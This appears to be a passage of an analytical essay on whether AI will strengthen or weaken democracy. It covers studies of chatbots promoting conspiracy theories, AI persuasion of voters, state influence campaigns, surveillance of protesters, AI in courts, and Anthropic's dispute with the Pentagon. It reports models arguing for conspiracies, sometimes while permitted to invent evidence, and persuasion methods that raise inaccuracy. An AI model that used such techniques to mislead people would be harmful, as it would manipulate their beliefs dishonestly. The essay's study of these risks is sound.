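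The AI in that experiment argued for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI argues for falsehoods. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI instructed to either promote or debunk it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

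| AI model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage. Claude, which Amodei's company makes, raised belief in conspiracies the most, though the researchers had told the last three models that they could invent evidence. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a preference for accuracy into a model, but a dictatorship that trains its own models can leave it out.

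Costello and colleagues also found that a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, more than reversed the effect of the first. The share of participants willing to post in favor of the conspiracy fell by about 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation, but rose by less than 9 points after a conversation promoting it, with any model. Both results favor the truth where people can hear from both sides, but a government that controls every chatbot its citizens use can prevent the correcting conversation.

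Similar methods can change opinions in ordinary politics. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Labels offer little protection, since *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages shifted views on policies by nearly 10 points whether or not readers knew that AI had written them.

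The largest study casts doubt on Amodei's idea that a technical lead would win the information war. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model made it only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and always choosing that reply, helped more. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a much larger commercial model, so a government several years behind in AI could get similar results with the same method.

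They also found that models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but that more of those claims were then wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with nearly 30 percent of claims inaccurate. The errors seem to be a side effect, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A democracy that insisted on accuracy might therefore lose less persuasive power than these figures suggest.

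The participants were volunteers in paid surveys who talked for about nine minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such conversations. Amodei worries about an AI companion that learns about someone over years and shapes all of their opinions, which these experiments can't measure. Personalizing the arguments added less than one point in the British study, but those models had only a few facts about each person.

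### How governments have used AI for propaganda

So far, governments have used AI in more ordinary ways. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, which it describes in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russians ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for and who produced much of what the center published (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). The Iranians invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names (The Straits Times, *OpenAI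 says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026).

OpenAI found that false stories in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did. AI makes text easy to produce, but propagandists still have to find an audience for it. This evidence is incomplete because OpenAI can see only the campaigns that use its products.

A case from February 2026 is more troubling for Amodei's argument. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The wider effort included forged documents and mass complaints against dissidents' accounts. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* adds that related work continued with other tools after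 the refusals. The refusal by one of the best American models therefore did little good, because a weaker model could do the same work.

### An adviser for dissidents

Popović's methods show what a good adviser could add. In *Blueprint for Revolution*, he describes how activists from his movement, Otpor, left a stick and a barrel with Milošević's face on it in a Belgrade shopping street. Passers-by lined up to hit the barrel. The police had nobody obvious to arrest, so they took the barrel away, and photographs of this made the government look ridiculous. The prank let people show their contempt at little risk and see how many others shared it.

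Amodei imagines a superhuman version of Popović "in everyone's pocket". Private advice is limited, because a million people could each learn from a chatbot that the government is unpopular without knowing that the others knew it too. The adviser would need to suggest acts that others can see, like the barrel, or run anonymous polls and publish the results. Small successes could matter a great deal. In Granovetter's failed protest, all 100 people would join if one person were persuaded to lower his threshold from 2 to 1.

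A government can use the same arithmetic to suppress protests. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned that powerful AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, even people who never say so openly. In Granovetter's original crowd, the police could keep the protest from starting by arresting only the person with a threshold of 0. If they arrested the person with a threshold of 5 instead, the protest would stop at five people.

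Real crowds are less fragile, but finding the first few people still matters. Suppose 200 people will each join a protest once enough others have, with two people at each threshold from 0 to 99. A single arrest no longer stops the protest, but a government can prevent it by arresting the two people with a threshold of 0. If it waits until 20 people are in the street, another 22 are already willing to join. Surveillance that identifies likely leaders early is therefore much more useful to a ruler than force used later.

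Evidence from China suggests that even today's surveillance technology, which is far weaker than the AI Amodei expects, has some effect on protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and three co-authors matched reports of local unrest with records of nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition technology. In places that had bought more of it, weather that usually brings people out to protest then led to fewer protests. Companies that won the contracts also later developed more commercial software, so repression and innovation reinforced each other. Local officials may have tightened control in other ways at the same time, so the cameras' exact effect is hard to isolate.

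### Rulers who need fewer enforcers

Amodei argued in January 2026 that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how cruel they are willing to be. AI-enabled autocracies, he wrote, "would not have such limits". Drones could follow every citizen, and software could do the work of informers.

History supports the first half of this argument. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready in Leipzig on October 9, 1989, but did not shoot. Most of the police in Belgrade also held back on the day Milošević fell in 2000. For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They think one reason is that soldiers and police are more likely to change sides when protesters are peaceful. Like protesters,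 soldiers find it safer to disobey when others already have, so disobedience can spread among them. Replacing them with drones that always obey would prevent this.

A ruler would still need some people to run the data centers and maintain the drones. With fewer of them, each would have more power, which might make a coup easier. But people who seized a drone army would have little reason to hold elections. The ruler might also lose control of the AI, which would not help the citizens either.

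On one reading, this restates a condition of Amodei's 2024 hope rather than defeating it. He explains that autocracies would be hard to overthrow because "the populations don't have powerful AI to defend themselves", and his earlier hope already assumed that dissidents would have AI that dictators could not block. That hope was also conditional on democracies leading.

But the argument about enforcers raises a problem that a lead in AI can't solve. A dictator needs only AI that is good enough to watch and control unarmed people, so he could be safe at home even if democracies were three years ahead. Good advice from AI wouldn't protect dissidents from drones either. For the 2024 hope to remain realistic, the coalition would have to keep autocracies from getting AI that can replace police and informers, or else intervene inside those countries.

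In 2026 Amodei wants export controls, and he also wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and the world to treat the worst uses of AI for repression as crimes against humanity. This program is much more forceful than the free flow of information he relied on in 2024. It comes late for surveillance, since Chinese police already have working facial recognition. The hope that AI will weaken authoritarian rule is more realistic for autocracies that must buy their AI abroad, if the sellers are democracies that refuse to supply tools for repression. But China sells such tools, and Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarian rule may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy from it.

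## Fairer courts, better services and limits on power

Existing democracies promise everyone equal treatment under the law but often fail to provide it. Amodei asks whether AI could help them keep that promise in courts, public debate and government offices. People have begun to test this. But using AI this way also requires someone to restrain whoever runs it, an issue that became actively disputed in 2026.

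### Repeatable judgments in court

Lawmakers can't write a precise rule for every situation, so courts rely on vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment". Judges apply these standards unevenly, sometimes with bias or favoritism. Ordinary software has helped little because programmers can't turn them into code. Amodei thinks AI is the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way".

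Amodei proposes that AI assist judges rather than replace them. AI could also monitor police and courts for violations of basic rights. Researchers would study how developers had trained each system. They would also look for hidden bias with interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings in a way that nobody can examine a judge's mind.

A repeatable judgment can still be unfair. Imagine 10,000 defendants, of whom 1,000 speak a minority dialect. Human judges get one case in ten wrong, and their errors follow no pattern. An AI system makes far fewer errors, but all of them hurt dialect speakers, because it has learned to rate their speech as less credible.

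| Who decides | Total errors | Errors against dialect speakers | Total errors if three vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with scattered errors | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| One AI system with a repeated error | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The system makes fewer errors overall and always decides identical cases the same way, whereas two judges hearing the same case would disagree 18 percent of the time. But a dialect speaker's risk of a wrong decision rises from 10 percent to 40 percent. A panel of three judges goes wrong only when at least two of them err on the same case, but using three copies of the system doesn't help because they all make the same mistake.

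The example is too generous to judges, because real judges' errors do have patterns. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2023 that Black men received federal sentences 13.4 percent longer than white men did, after it accounted for differences such as criminal history. Developers can also correct a repeated error in an AI system everywhere once somebody finds it. Amodei's proposal therefore depends on whether auditors can find such errors.

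Experiments have mostly measured consistency. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Prompts meant to make the model act more like a human judge failed. In a later experiment, participants had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, but AI models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

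Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, doubts that following precedent and ignoring sympathy make AI a better judge. He points out that law students do the same, and few people would want them on the bench. A judge should ignore a defendant's charm but show mercy when the law calls for it. Some legal standards are also supposed to change. Since 1958 the US Supreme Court has read "cruel and unusual" in light of "evolving standards of decency". An AI that followed past rulings could freeze the meaning of "cruel and unusual", and a company that retrained the AI could change that meaning without any court's approval.

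Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional criminal cases. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. But the researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so any bias the judges shared would count as correct. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, AI "jurors" in sexual assault cases were more consistent than people and less likely to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

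Some bias is harder to see. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and three co-authors asked models to convict or acquit a hypothetical defendant based on a short statement unrelated to the crime. The models convicted 68.7 percent of the time for statements in African American English and 62.1 percent for statements in standard English. Some of the same models described Black people favorably when the researchers asked about them directly, so an auditor who only asked about race would have missed this bias.

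Newer models can be biased in the other direction. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that models screening job applicants favored Black and female candidates once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. They then located the internal signals for race and gender in several open models and neutralized them, which usually cut the gap to below 1 percent. This is good evidence for Amodei's claim about interpretability, but Karvonen and Marks knew which traits to look for. An auditor might not think to check for a less obvious bias, such as one against people who write in short sentences.

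Most federal judges already use AI in some way, according to surveys that Posner cites. In a February 2026 opinion, Judge Edith Jones of a federal appeals court warned that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to LegalTech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026). AI can become a substitute without any formal decision if busy judges sign whatever it drafts.

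### Helping citizens agree

Amodei also hopes AI can help citizens find common ground. The best-known experiment on this appeared in the same month as his essay. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political legitimacy depends on free and reasoned discussion. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiment, mostly in groups of about five.

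In one experiment, each member of a group wrote an opinion on a divisive question, such as immigration or the minimum wage. An AI drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each person would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick the one with the broadest support. The members then criticized that statement and the AI revised it. They preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and the results weren't binding.

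In a larger project in 2025, local officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what the area should be like in 25 years. They used Polis, a tool from the Computational Democracy Project, which Amodei mentions in his essay. Nearly 8,000 people proposed about 4,000 ideas and voted on them more than a million times, and Google's AI helped sort and summarize the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80 percent agreement.

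That is much more participation than a town meeting gets. But the participants volunteered, and people agree more easily on a wish list than on whose taxes should pay for it. AI can show people where they agree, but turning that agreement into a decision requires a binding procedure, and here the officials remained free to ignore the results.

### Public services

Slow courts are both unjust and a poor public service. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and a backlog of 2.26 million cases. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to receive the tool with training in its use, the tool with a general course on technology and law, or the general course alone.

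Districts with more judges who had both the tool and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, though appeal rates are an imperfect measure of quality because people without money may not appeal a bad ruling. The quality of written opinions did not decline, and the researchers found little change in gender or religious bias in the judges' language. They estimate that each dollar spent on the tool saved the courts about $38.

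Judges who received the training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those who took the general course. They also more often asked it to improve or summarize text, and asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, which reduced the risk of relying on invented law.

New York City launched a public chatbot, MyCity, in October 2023 to help business owners follow local rules. In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup reported that, according to the bot, employers could take a share of workers' tips, landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. The city kept the bot online with warnings that its answers might be wrong. In January 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced that he would shut it down.

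Today's models are much better than the one New York used. The more lasting difference is that a Pakistani judge can check a suggested ruling against the statute, while a shop owner who asks a chatbot because he doesn't know the law is poorly placed to catch an error. Amodei imagines an AI "whose job is to give you everything you're legally entitled to". To make such an AI dependable, a government could promise not to penalize anyone who followed its official AI's advice in good faith, which would give the government its own reason to get the answers right.

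### Limits on governments

Amodei's plan relies on democracies to use AI responsibly, and the United States would be the most powerful of them. In its 2026 report, the V-Dem Institute no longer classed the country as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. The report still classed it as an electoral democracy and rated its elections about as highly as before, but found that checks on the president, especially by Congress, had weakened sharply. Amodei's own warnings matter most when such checks are weak. V-Dem's ratings rest on experts' judgments, which some political scientists think exaggerate democratic decline.

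In January 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". Existing law may not prevent such surveillance. He argues that an American government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now use the recordings to infer each citizen's loyalties. He would support new laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to stop this.

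Amodei is wary of fully autonomous weapons, though he thinks democracies may need them to defend themselves. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army on their own. In June 2026 he proposed that such weapons be subject to court orders, legislation and control by senior officers, and that judges or a legal panel might hold an "off switch". He would ban their domestic use, including by police. He would also stop government agencies from getting around privacy law by buying Americans' data from private companies.

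The off switch shows how hard this is. A president who wanted to misuse the drones could order the technicians who maintain them to disconnect it. The switch would protect the public only if those technicians refused or if the weapons could not run without the court's continuing approval. Requiring that approval would give a foreign enemy an obvious target.

Amodei proposes a right to AI advice. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government was using against them. He suggests basing the right on due process, administrative law or the Sixth Amendment. Because the Sixth Amendment guarantees a lawyer only in criminal cases, relying on it alone would leave out people fighting deportation or the loss of benefits.

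Having an AI as capable as the government's wouldn't put a citizen on equal terms with an agency, which could run thousands of copies on a case while the citizen had one, and might hold records that the citizen's AI never saw. To be useful, a right to equally capable AI would therefore also have to cover computing power and access to evidence. Even so, a poor defendant with an excellent AI adviser would be much better off than one with an overworked lawyer or none at all.

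### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

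On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use a law on essential production to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the terms. President Trump then accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

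The Pentagon's argument has democratic force because voters elected the president, not Anthropic, and a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. But a company that turns down a contract doesn't block those operations if the government can buy elsewhere, as Hegseth said it could. The label went much further than switching suppliers.

On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The judge noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

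A month later a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, dissented (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Katsas's worry is reasonable, since a developer could change a model in ways a buyer would not notice, but it applies to every AI supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

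The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, based on three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

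Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's refusal protects Americans from surveillance only as long as other companies also refuse. Anthropic could not enforce its own terms, because it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude. A law would bind every supplier and agency, which is a good reason for Amodei to propose his limits to Congress.

### Who gave Anthropic a mandate?

Some critics with no sympathy for the Pentagon also object that nobody elected Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking the public whether to build a technology that could replace their labor. Companies ask people only how to adjust it. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for Claude, but Anthropic decided what to do with the answers. Lovely compares Amodei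 to an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapons and is merely open to letting governments have a say.

Companies built railways and the internet without a public vote, so the lack of one can't be the whole objection. Lovely's stronger point is that Amodei himself thinks this technology could cause human extinction, which few inventors have believed about their products. Elected governments could still stop him, and he has asked them for tighter rules. But a law passed after companies have built powerful AI may come too late to give the public a choice.

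Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) focuses on the outside evaluators in Amodei's pacing plan. Karpf writes that bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them, whereas evaluators would be at an AI company at the company's invitation. They would also earn much less than the engineers they worked beside and might hope to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to stop the fraud there.

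One critic's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself goes too far. In June, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous models. Both would also constrain Anthropic. He also wrote that AI can't safely be left entirely to either companies or governments. The criticism of voluntary evaluators still holds until those measures become law.

In November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Open Magazine, Amodei replied that people should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and that the case against autocrats applies equally to rule by AI. He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving, designing medicines and writing software.

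This reply answers the charge that Amodei wants AI to rule, but not Lovely's question about who decided to build it. In September a CBS interviewer had asked whether he would give the technology to the government. Amodei said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then softened this to "some kind of oversight" or joint governance that would take years to arrange. He worries that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. That worry is fair after the Pentagon dispute, but his position leaves Anthropic in control while joint governance is being arranged.

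The line between performing tasks and governing is hardest to draw in the institutions Amodei hopes to improve. An AI that drafts rulings is performing a task, but a judge who accepts nearly every draft has handed over the decision, which is part of governing. A court could guard against this by having judges reach their own conclusions in a random sample of cases before they see the AI's, and by publishing how often the two differ.
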